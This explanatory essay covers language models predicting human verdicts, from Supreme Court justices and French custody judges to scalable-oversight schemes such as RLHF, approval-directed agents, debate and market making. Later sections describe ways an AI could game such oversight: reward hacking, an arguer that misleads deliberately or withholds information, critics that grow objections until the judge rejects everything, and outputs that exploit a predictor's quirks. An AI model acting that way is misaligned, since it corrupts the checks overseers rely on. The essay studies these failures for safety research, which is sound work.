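The data from the hearing included how often each justice questioned each side, whether the questions were friendly, and who interrupted whom. Justices tend to ask more questions of the side they will vote against. In a study of 28 cases that John Roberts published around the time he became chief justice, the side that received more questions lost 86% of the time.

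The most striking example is Neil Gorsuch, whose votes the model predicted correctly about 55% of the time without oral argument, no better than always guessing "reverse", and 70% of the time with it. Stiglitz suggests that Gorsuch's approach to the law is too complicated for the model to infer from the written materials. Without the hearing, the model already predicted Sotomayor and Jackson about as well as other justices, so he thinks the hearing may help with them because they reveal more of their views when they ask questions.

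Other justices' remarks can also help predict a justice's vote. Clarence Thomas often says little, but the model learned that he tends to vote to reverse when Sotomayor criticises the side defending the lower court's decision. A profile of one person alone would not contain this kind of evidence about colleagues.

### Is the model predicting a person or a party?

Republican presidents appointed six of the current U.S. Supreme Court justices and Democratic presidents appointed three. Anyone who follows American politics could guess how each group will vote on abortion or guns, and would get many votes right without knowing anything else about the justices.

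In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. They conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability, because much of the accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's ordinary ideological alignment. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

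Wrongly predicting a split lowers a model's accuracy on votes more than its accuracy on case outcomes. If a model predicts that six conservative justices will vote to reverse and three liberal justices will vote to affirm, but all nine vote to reverse, it gets the case right and three votes wrong.

Stiglitz's results fit this explanation. His model predicted 86% of votes in cases that the Court decided 6–3, often along ideological lines, but only 75% in unanimous cases and 66% in 7–2 cases. It correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court releases its most controversial decisions, compared with 67% of those decided from March to May.

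But ideology can also mislead the model. In *Thompson v. United States*, a man had been convicted of making false statements to a bank regulator, and the Court had to decide whether the law also covered statements that were misleading but not false. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas would uphold the conviction, probably because they are usually unsympathetic to criminal defendants, but they voted to reverse it. According to Stiglitz, their commitment to the literal text of the law mattered more to them here.

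Ideology is a real fact about a justice, so a simulation can fairly use it. It serves the same purpose as a demographic profile but is much more informative than age or race. To test whether a model's predictions reflect more than ideology, researchers could compare them with a rule that all the conservatives vote together and all the liberals vote together. The most informative votes would be those in which a justice votes differently from her usual group.

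### Predicting a justice from her legal philosophy

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced LePhilBench, a stricter benchmark that replaces the justice's name with a profile of how the justice thinks about law.

The profile has fourteen dimensions, such as whether judges should follow the text of a law or its purpose, and whether the meaning of the Constitution is fixed or evolves. On each dimension, a language model scores each of the justice's earlier opinions −1 for one side, +1 for the other, or 0 if the side is unclear. The justice's position on that dimension is the average of the nonzero scores. For example, scores of −1, −1, 0 and +1 give a position of −0.33.

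Models label opinions quite well. Three law-trained people labelled 220 opinions on the same dimensions as the models and agreed with each other 69% of the time. The leading models agreed with them almost as often. For most models, the most common disagreement was answering "hard to say" when a person had picked a side.

The prediction test uses 110 cases, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent. The model makes two predictions per case, one for the author of the Court's opinion and one for the dissenter. Each time, it receives the facts, a yes/no legal question and that justice's profile, and predicts the justice's answer. The two justices always disagree, so a model that ignores the profile gives the same answer for both and is right exactly half the time.

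| Model | Authors of the Court's opinion | Dissenters | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 89.1% | 53.3% | 71.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 80.0% | 57.0% | 68.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.5% | 48.8% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.2% | 35.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.7% | 20.3% | 51.5% |
| Average of ten models | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |
| Average without a profile | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |

The profile helps most with dissenters, raising the models' accuracy from 9.1% to 40.6%, though that is still below chance. Without a profile, the models gave the Court's answer 90.9% of the time. With one, they gave the dissenting answer for 40.6% of the dissenters and, mistakenly, for 17.1% of the judges who wrote the Court's opinions. If the profiles contained nothing useful, these two rates would be the same. They differ by 23.5 points, and half of that difference is the models' 11.7-point gain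 over chance.

### What if the model remembers the case?

The 90.9% is suspiciously high. The models in LePhilBench had only a summary of the facts and a question, while Stiglitz's model had the transcript of the hearing and was right in about 77% of the cases in which at least one justice dissented. The Court decided all of the LePhilBench cases by June 2025, and the models came out in 2026, so they probably mostly remembered how the Court had ruled, as Zheng and colleagues also believe.

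Memory of the ruling alone can't raise the overall score above 50%, which is the main strength of the design. But a model that remembers that the Court reached a conservative result over a dissent, and knows that the unnamed justice is liberal, can infer that she probably dissented. That is much easier than predicting her vote before anyone knows the result, so a lawyer can't use the 61.7% to judge how accurate these profiles would be for a case still before the Court.

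A model might also recognise the justice from the profile. The test covers only fourteen people, all famous, and a profile of someone strongly attached to the Constitution's original meaning and willing to abandon precedent would suggest Thomas to most lawyers. If the model has memorised who dissented, it can answer from memory instead of reasoning from the profile. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing models on unfamiliar cases and with altered profiles. If a model still gave the real justice's answer after the profile was reversed, it would probably be relying on memory.

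The profile may also be another way of describing ideology. One of its dimensions explicitly covers conservative and liberal views of government. Removing it left a gain of 10.1 points, compared with 11.9 for the full profile built in the same way. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the other thirteen dimensions are informative in their own right. They do contain information, but several of them, such as whether the law may treat groups differently to correct disadvantages, also divide conservatives from liberals. Removing the one explicitly political dimension therefore doesn't remove ideology from the profile.

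When the model received only one of the fourteen dimensions, its predictions improved for all but one of them. The exception was whether judges should follow precedent. Perhaps justices of all views cite precedent when it supports them, so their opinions are little help in predicting how they will treat the next precedent.

### Thirteen French judges

Supreme Court justices are too few and too well known to show how much we can learn about an ordinary judge from her record. Child custody cases in France are a better test in some ways. French law lists factors a judge may consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but doesn't say how to weigh them.

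*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) used 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts, each deciding whether one child would live with the mother, the father or both. Llama 3.3 extracted the facts from the written judgments, including what each parent asked for and whether they lived near the school. Conventional statistical models then used those facts to predict the rulings. Zambrano trained a separate set of models on each of the thirteen judges with the most rulings, and a general set on all the other judges' rulings. The thirteen judges have pseudonyms because French law forbids profiling named judges.

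The scores below use F1, averaged over the three outcomes so that rare outcomes count as much as common ones. Each score is an average of Zambrano's results for random forests, a type of model that combines many decision trees.

| Model used to predict a judge's rulings | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained on that judge | 84.6 |
| Trained on many other judges | 79.2 |
| Trained on one of the other twelve judges | 78.5 |

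With this method, a judge's own model beat the general one for all thirteen judges, although the general model was trained on far more rulings. With each of two other methods, the judge's own model did better for nine of the thirteen. Zambrano concludes that judges have stable individual patterns that don't transfer to other judges.

The results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Using a model trained on a different judge lowered the score by about six points on average, so most of what the model had learned carried over. Some models even scored higher on another judge's rulings than on those of the judge they were trained on. The model for Judge Faubers scored 83 on Faubers's rulings and 92 on Kochias's. The test sets were small, with between 62 and 165 rulings per judge, so individual scores could easily be several points off.

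A judge's own model may also have had an unfair advantage. Many cases involved several children, and the sizes of the test sets suggest that Zambrano split the data by child, not by case. If so, a model could be trained on the ruling about one child and tested on the ruling about her brother, which would involve the same parents and facts and usually have the same result. Only the judge's own model would benefit, because the other models weren't trained on that family. Putting all the children from a family in either the training set or the test set would show how much of the five-point advantage remains.

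The facts come from the judgment, which the judge wrote after deciding. A judge who has awarded custody to the mother may describe the father's involvement less warmly. Zambrano tried to choose facts that were available before the decision and didn't hint at the result. He points out that earlier models could have relied on such hints when they predicted decisions of France's highest civil and criminal court with at least 97% accuracy, because that court tends to introduce a losing argument with one stock phrase and a winning argument with another.

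In a simpler experiment, which Zambrano also describes, Medvedeva and colleagues trained a model on only the surnames of the judges in each European Court of Human Rights case, and it predicted 65% of outcomes correctly. The surnames also reveal which country is being sued, because the judge elected for that country normally sits on the case. Some countries lose much more often than others, so the model's accuracy doesn't show that the judges' identities determined the results.

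The custody models offer some clues about how judges differ. The parents' and children's requests mattered most for every judge. Practical matters such as housing and work accounted for about 31% of the model's decisions for the judge called Echevin but only 9% for Kochias. Evidence of abuse, neglect or addiction played almost no part for most judges but accounted for 11% for Kochias. These differences resemble the person-and-question part of a survey answer.

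### Asking the model to rule instead

A simpler approach is to give a model the case and ask for its own ruling. In two experiments that compared models' rulings with those of real court judges, the models followed the law more strictly than the judges did.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The original researchers varied whether the precedent supported upholding or overturning the conviction, and whether the defendant was a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the court. His character was legally irrelevant, but the federal judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent little weight. GPT-4o relied more on the precedent and less on sympathy, as did law students in the original experiment. Posner and Saran also tried to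 make GPT-4o behave like a federal judge through prompting, but failed.

A war crimes appeal is an unusual case for an American judge, so Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with an ordinary one in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). In the new case, a woman is badly hurt in a car that her friend was driving. Her damages come to $750,000, but Kansas law would limit the award to $250,000 and Nebraska law would not. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

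Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming's firm rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which the court applies the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute. The experimenters intended this to be the state where both people lived, which was never the state where they crashed.

GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges had given it 52% of the time. Neither the model nor the judges were noticeably swayed by which party was more sympathetic.

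The judges' answers were less random than 52% suggests. They chose Nebraska law, which compensates the victim in full, in 69% of their cases, although it was correct in only 54%. Posner and Saran think many judges dislike limits on damages. The judges avoided the limit more often under South Dakota's standard, which leaves room for judgment, than under Wyoming's rule.

A model can answer a legal question well and still predict judges' rulings poorly. GPT-5 always followed the law and the judges did so 52% of the time, so its ruling would have matched a judge's only about 52% of the time. Always guessing "Nebraska", the outcome that compensated the victim, would have matched 69% of the time.

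The prompt told GPT-5 to act as a federal judge and decide the case, not to predict how judges would rule. It might have done better if asked what most judges would do. But as models get better at legal reasoning, their own rulings may become worse predictions of what judges decide. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, whereas GPT-4o and some other models were reluctant to limit damages, as the judges were.

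It is also unclear whether GPT-5 was the better judge. Posner and Saran point out that a standard gives judges discretion, so a judge who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota may not have made a mistake. People have long disagreed about whether judges should sometimes bend the law to avoid an unjust result. If they should, a model that never does so fails to do part of a judge's job. Either way, a simulation of a judge has to reproduce that judge's departures from the law.

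### Experts outside the courts

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes the best-known early attempt to simulate an expert. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers from the model to each. Readers saw Dennett's answer alongside the model's four and tried to pick out his.

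Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time, while guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The researchers had expected the experts to do much better. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Ordinary participants, who were asked to spot a real philosopher's answer, did little better than guessing.

The Dennett experiment measured whether a model's answers sounded like him, not whether they reached his conclusions, though people often cite it as evidence that a model can stand in for an expert. A model could imitate his jokes and favourite examples while defending a view he rejected, and a reader who didn't know his position might choose the model's answer. Dennett had also written about many of these subjects for decades, so the model could have drawn on views he had already published. A simulation would be more useful if it could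 predict his verdict on an argument he had never seen. Testing this would require scoring the verdict separately from the prose.

In a 2026 astronomy study, language models agreed with each other more than they agreed with human readers. It is therefore risky to treat agreement between models as a sign that they have predicted an expert correctly, since they may all share the same mistaken idea of what the expert would think.

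Like court judges, doctors and peer reviewers (the scientists who judge whether a paper deserves publication) repeatedly make the same kinds of decision. Their records are harder to study because journals usually keep reviewers' names secret and hospitals keep patients' files confidential. But a journal could run the test itself by giving a model one reviewer's past reports, asking it to predict her verdicts on papers she hasn't yet read, and comparing the predictions with other reviewers' verdicts on the same papers.

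The journal could also ask the reviewer to judge some of the papers again a few months later to measure her retest agreement, which can't be measured for a Supreme Court justice.

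## How can oversight of AI use a predicted verdict?

If Ana needs 20 minutes to check a summary against the original report, 10,000 summaries would take her more than 3,300 hours, well over a year of full-time work. A model could predict all her verdicts in an afternoon, and she could check a few hundred of the summaries herself to estimate how often the predictions are right. The term *scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let people supervise AI work they could not reliably check unaided. Several of these methods depend on predicting what a person would conclude.

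AI developers already use predicted verdicts on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a chatbot is trained on far more requests than human raters could read, so a reward model scores its replies instead, usually by predicting the raters' pooled preference.

Human labels are expensive, and developers typically collect them in advance, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. As the chatbot changes during training, its replies look less and less like the ones the raters saw. Some developers therefore have a language model judge the replies directly, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. This is faster, but the verdict is the model's own and not a prediction of anyone else's.

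Raters also work quickly. RLHF trains a model on the supervisor's "immediate, superficial volition", as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) put it in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, and not on what she would want after more thought. A rater who spends one minute on a summary will probably miss a wrong date. A reward model may correctly predict that she will approve the summary, but her approval is poor evidence that the summary is accurate. Several proposals try instead to predict the verdict she would reach after checking the facts and hearing the objections.

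### Predicting slow verdicts from quick ones

Careful verdicts are too expensive to collect by the million, so Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to predict them using a few careful verdicts and many quick ones. The project was a collaboration between Oxford researchers and the research organisation Ought.

They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people judged whether a quantity was above or below some figure, such as whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. Without looking anything up, people gave a probability after 15 seconds, and could revise it during the next minute and again during another three minutes. In the other task, people judged whether a politician's statement was true. They could search the web and had up to eight minutes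 in total.

The researchers then hid most of the slow answers and had algorithms predict them. The scores below are average squared errors, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Estimates, all slow answers available for training | Estimates, 3% available | Politics, all available | Politics, 3% available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
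| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

With 97% of the slow answers hidden, the best algorithm kept roughly two-thirds of its advantage over always predicting 50%. But the test was too easy in one respect, because people's slow answers turned out to be similar to their quick ones, so the quick ones were bound to be a decent substitute.

The project also didn't show that the algorithms could predict individuals. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and one of the two best algorithms ignored who was answering. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test and recommended tasks that require more research from participants and allow richer answers. They had tried asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

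As the last row of the table shows, a predictor given every correct answer did worse than one that always predicted 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong.

Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* links the project to a larger plan in which people would reach better judgments with help from AI, and developers would train a fast model to predict those judgments. The fast model could then help people reach still better judgments, which developers would use to train the next model.

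### Acting on predicted approval

A system could also use predicted verdicts to choose its own actions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes such a system, an AI agent called Arthur, in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

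Because Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, he can oversee many agents at once. The hypothetical Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts can have hours to think about each decision, a team of assistants and the benefit of hindsight. But Arthur is limited by Hugh's ability to recognise a good action. In a chess game, Arthur plays the move that Hugh would rate highest after long thought, even if a better one exists. To address this, Christiano suggests improving the overseer along with the agent, for example by having Arthur advise Hugh.

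Hugh also has to choose his ratings carefully, because Arthur is uncertain what they will be. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates an unnecessary stop 0.995, because it does little harm, stopping has an expected rating of just over 0.995, so Arthur stops.

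Christiano suggests that Arthur predict what Hugh would say after thinking for a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. Christiano worries that very long reflection could change Hugh's priorities or even convince Hugh that he lives in a simulation. In high-stakes cases, Christiano also wants Arthur to consult the real Hugh sometimes, even when Arthur's prediction is correct, because Arthur cannot always detect its own errors.

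That precaution seems wise because today's simulations are poor at capturing how one person differs from others. If Arthur's model of Hugh gives generic answers, as many survey simulations do, Arthur will do what most people would approve of, even though Hugh may have been chosen as overseer because he notices things that most people miss.

### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to improve the verdict itself. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, and training rewards the one the judge picks. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

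The judge can decide such a debate without being able to solve the problem. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can only add two numbers at a time. One debater gives a false total and a total for each half. Her opponent points to the half that is wrong, and she has to split that half the same way. After about ten steps, they disagree about a single addition that the judge can check.

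Training needs a verdict on thousands of debates, so in practice a model usually has to supply it. To compare methods, researchers often measure how accurate the judge is after the debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that a judge who believes everything would also look accurate, because current models mostly argue for the correct answer when they can choose. They propose measuring how much more a system earns by arguing for the truth:

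agent score difference = ln(judge's probability for the true answer when the system argues for it) − ln(judge's probability for the false answer when the system argues for that)

If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, the difference is zero, because lying is rewarded as much as honesty. In a small test by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, with 100 school mathematics questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate rewarded honesty more than any other method they tried. Letting the judge question a single adviser was worse than giving the judge no adviser.

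### Market making

Debate still needs someone to judge every argument. A model could instead learn to predict what a person would conclude after hearing all of them. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2018) defines a similar target for advising people on decisions, namely the judgment a person holds after carefully examining arguments and counterarguments.

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposes an algorithm for this. It involves a predictor, an arguer and a person, who could be Ana:

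1. The predictor reads a yes/no question and the arguments so far, and estimates the probability that Ana will finally say yes.
2. The arguer looks for the argument that would move her furthest from that estimate. To avoid asking her every time, the algorithm measures the shift in the predictor's next estimate.
3. The argument joins the list, and the first two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.
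4. Ana reads the whole list and gives her own probability.
5. Her answer trains the predictor, while the arguer learns from the shifts it caused.

Write p for the predictor's estimate in one round and h for Ana's final probability. The two models' scores for that round are:

predictor's penalty = −[h × ln p + (1 − h) × ln(1 − p)]

arguer's reward = |next p − p|

Suppose the question is whether a summary is accurate, and Ana's final answer is 0.30.

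| Round | Estimate | Argument | Next estimate | Arguer's reward | Predictor's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | The summary dates a merger to 2019, but the report says 2016 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.20 | A table in the report also gives 2019 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.35 | The table may describe a different merger | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

The lowest possible penalty is 0.61, for an estimate of exactly 0.30. The predictor's first estimate gets the largest penalty, so training lowers its first estimates on similar summaries. Eventually its first estimate should allow for objections before anyone raises them, and the arguer will have nothing to gain. Developers would then use the predictor without the arguer.

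The name comes from prediction markets, where the price of a bet reflects how likely traders think an event is. The predictor's estimate of Ana's verdict corresponds to that price, and the arguer is rewarded for changing the estimate. If the estimate is stable, no remaining argument should change Ana's mind.

The arguer must maximize only its reward for the current round. Hubinger notes that it might otherwise release information slowly to collect more reward. An arguer that maximized its total reward could also mislead on purpose. In the example, it could first raise the estimate from 0.80 to 0.95 with a false claim and then point out the wrong date, earning 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.90 instead of 0.60.

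Ana also has a harder task in market making than in debate, because she has to reach the right conclusion from the list of arguments rather than just say which of two is better. To add 1,024 numbers two at a time, she would need a list of about a thousand arguments. Hubinger's response was to let arguments include the predictor's own estimates for smaller parts of the problem, but Ana would then rely on answers she can't check.

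### What if the person hasn't finished thinking?

Another objection is that if training always ends after, say, ten rounds, the predictor learns what Ana thinks at that point, which may be almost arbitrary if she is still changing her mind. One critic imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it for centuries since, and a few rounds of argument then would mostly have revealed that person's background and temperament.

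Hubinger replied that he intends training to continue until the estimates settle, not for a fixed number of rounds. But the predictor may later face a question that takes Ana far longer to settle than anything in its training. He said he could not predict what it would do then, because that depends on how neural networks generalise. If it was honestly trying to report her settled view, he guessed it would not have learned a fixed cutoff, because a cutoff isn't the simplest rule. He was less confident that it would be honest, and expected that developers would need to inspect its internal workings during training.

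This reply clarifies the goal but does not show that training would reach it. Hubinger also accepts that a settled view can be wrong, since some bad arguments may convince people more than any good argument does. Predictions would be most useful on questions that people cannot settle quickly, but developers have no final verdicts on those questions to train with.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a version of market making without any people. The same language model played both predictor and arguer for up to ten rounds, and nobody trained it on the results. The researchers compared the accuracy of its first and last answers on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. On average, Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the set, while GPT models gained up to about 3 points and lost 1 on questions about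 justice. One of the GPT models, gpt-oss-20b, became less accurate on four of the five sets.

The stopping rule was loose. Estimates counted as settled if the last three were within 0.2 of each other, so 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 would qualify even though the answer had just changed from no to yes. More importantly, the experiment had no human verdict to predict. It shows that a model can improve its answers by arguing with itself, but leaves open whether a model can learn to predict the conclusion a person would eventually reach.

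### Can a simulated judge replace a person?

Experiments with people are slow, so most researchers now test debate with a language model as the judge. The results apply to people only if the model reacts to arguments as people do. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which used only a model judge, warns that such a judge may not, especially on subjective questions where a judge's prior beliefs matter.

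*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a debate between two AIs with an argument from one. In the study, 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. After a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

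The researchers then had GPT-4o judge the same claims, using each participant's demographics and COVID beliefs as a profile. When the debaters knew the profile, these simulations were 78.5% accurate, well above the accuracy of the people they represented. Rahman and colleagues see this as promising for oversight, but it is a bad sign for using the simulations to predict those people's verdicts. A faithful simulation of someone who is right 70% of the time should also be right about 70% of the time.

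Agreement with the participants tells a similar story. After debate, simulations with a profile gave the same verdict as the person 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for GPT-4o without one. But two judges who are usually right will often agree anyway. If their mistakes were unrelated, judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree on about 61% of claims:

0.785 × 0.701 + 0.215 × 0.299 = 0.61

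The same calculation gives 58% for GPT-4o without a profile, which was 69.8% accurate. So the profile seems to have made GPT-4o better at judging the claims and, if anything, slightly worse at imitating the participants. This is only a rough check, because the accuracy and agreement figures may come from different transcripts. When a single adviser argued, however, profiles raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

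*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, found that people's and models' judgments can move in opposite directions. Its experiments involved 507 people and covered unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Roughly half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a specific claim, and either a person or a weaker model judged.

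| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People improved significantly, and a single adviser did not help them. Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma, a very small model, got much worse.

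The human result is encouraging but modest. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, and in a group that size the difference between 57.6% and 50% could be due to chance. The models also started with much more knowledge, so most had less room to improve.

Carro and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing models to hold a true or false belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief chose the correct claim 13.1% of the time before debate and 8.1% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, so the effect depends on the model. One explanation is that a model may treat an instructed belief as a role it has to keep playing, whereas a person who thinks that supersonic airliners never flew can discover that she was mistaken. A model that kept playing the role would miss the changes of mind that debate is supposed to produce.

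### Debate as a source of reward

A model judge can be useful if its verdicts are accurate enough to train on, even if it doesn't judge like any particular person. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where software can check the answers. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

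In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, the critic raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points. The judge also approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters in training because approving an incorrect solution rewards a mistake.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was about as good as the judge at spotting wrong solutions, so it could add little. The judge also tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both problems before using debate, although five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough.

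Their experiment didn't train anything on the judge's verdicts, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on such verdicts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model learned to solve problems and to criticise solutions. The judge never saw the correct answers and could solve only about 67% of the problems itself.

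| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it fell without a critic. This stability is probably more valuable than the two extra points, because without an answer key developers can't tell when to stop training.

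But the method needed a length limit on critiques. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, which led the judge to reject almost every solution. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error.

### Whose verdict should the model predict?

Oversight is hardest where experts disagree and, unlike in mathematics, there is no answer key. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may not. In AI safety research, running an experiment can be a crisp task, while deciding what it implies about the safety of a much more capable system is a fuzzy one.

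On some fuzzy tasks, human judgment is also systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until later experiments corrected them. A model that perfectly predicted their verdict would have been wrong about light. Bowkis and colleagues worry that there might not be time to correct a mistaken judgment about a dangerous AI system.

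Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a new system has a serious flaw at 2%, 5% and 40%. An ordinary reward model would learn something like their average, 16%, which none of them believes. A majority vote would call the system safe. Either way, the developer would not find out that one expert is much more worried than the others, and she may be the only one who knows about the relevant failure.

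Predicting each expert separately would preserve that information, if the predictions were good enough. But simulations of different experts on the same model are not independent opinions. When three experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 70% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. Adding more experts who make those same mistakes would not improve the result.

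Carro and colleagues' panels suggest that this is a practical problem. Increasing the number of model judges from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. When copies of one model discussed their verdicts, an outnumbered judge was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. The opposite was true in panels of different models. Voting did not help people much either. After debate, groups were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for individuals. Giving more weight to confident members raised the groups' accuracy to 65.3%.

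The choice of judge also depends on what the disagreement is about. If patients differ about which side effects they can tolerate, each patient's own verdict should count, and a panel of doctors can't settle it by voting. But when engineers disagree about whether a bridge will hold, their track records are a better guide than how many take each side. Many decisions about AI involve both kinds of disagreement, because people differ about how likely a system is to cause harm and about how much risk the public should accept.

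A developer may not need to pick one expert for a model to imitate. Ni and colleagues found that a model can estimate how divided raters will be without knowing who will say what. The developer could use similar estimates to send the cases likely to be most contested to real experts and rely on predictions for the rest. The experts would also have to review a random sample of the remaining cases to catch those where the model wrongly predicts agreement.

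## What goes wrong when a system is optimised for a predicted verdict?

Checking a random sample shows how accurate the predictions are on ordinary cases. But a system that searches for outputs with a high predicted verdict will find unusual ones, and the predictions may be much less accurate on those.

An output can get a high predicted verdict and still be bad, either because the prediction differs from the judge's real verdict or because the real verdict is wrong. If a simulation of Ana passes a summary that contains a mistake, the developer can find the mistake by asking Ana only if she would notice it herself.

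### Picking the highest score

Suppose a developer generates 100 summaries of the same report and publishes the one with the highest predicted rating from Ana, who would actually rate each of them 60 out of 100. The predictions are right on average, with random, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, or 25 points, so the published summary will have a predicted rating of about 85 even though Ana would rate it 60.

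Picking the summary with the highest predicted score introduces bias, because it favours summaries whose predicted scores are too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. A check on a random sample would have found no bias in these predictions.

Candidate summaries usually differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest predicted rating does some good. If Ana's real ratings vary as much as the errors do, the winner of 100 candidates has a predicted rating about 35 points above the average summary's, and about half of that lead is real. Choosing from 10,000 candidates instead raises the real lead from about 18 points to 27, but the overstatement grows by the same amount. A developer who knows how large the errors are can correct for the overstatement by discounting high scores.

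Rare, large errors are harder to correct. Suppose the predictions are fine for 999 summaries in 1,000, but the other one has a quirk of phrasing that earns it the highest possible predicted rating, although Ana would hate it. The chance that such a summary is among the candidates is only 1% with 10 candidates, but about 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. Training a chatbot on predicted verdicts also searches for high scores, across far more than 10,000 outputs.

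Real simulations also make systematic errors. They tend to miss what sets a person apart, so a simulation of Ana may not reflect how much she cares about dates. Selecting summaries by its scores would then not keep wrong dates out, and might favour a lively summary that contains one. To catch this, the developer can have Ana rate some of the selected summaries, as well as a random sample.

### Is the judge still an independent check?

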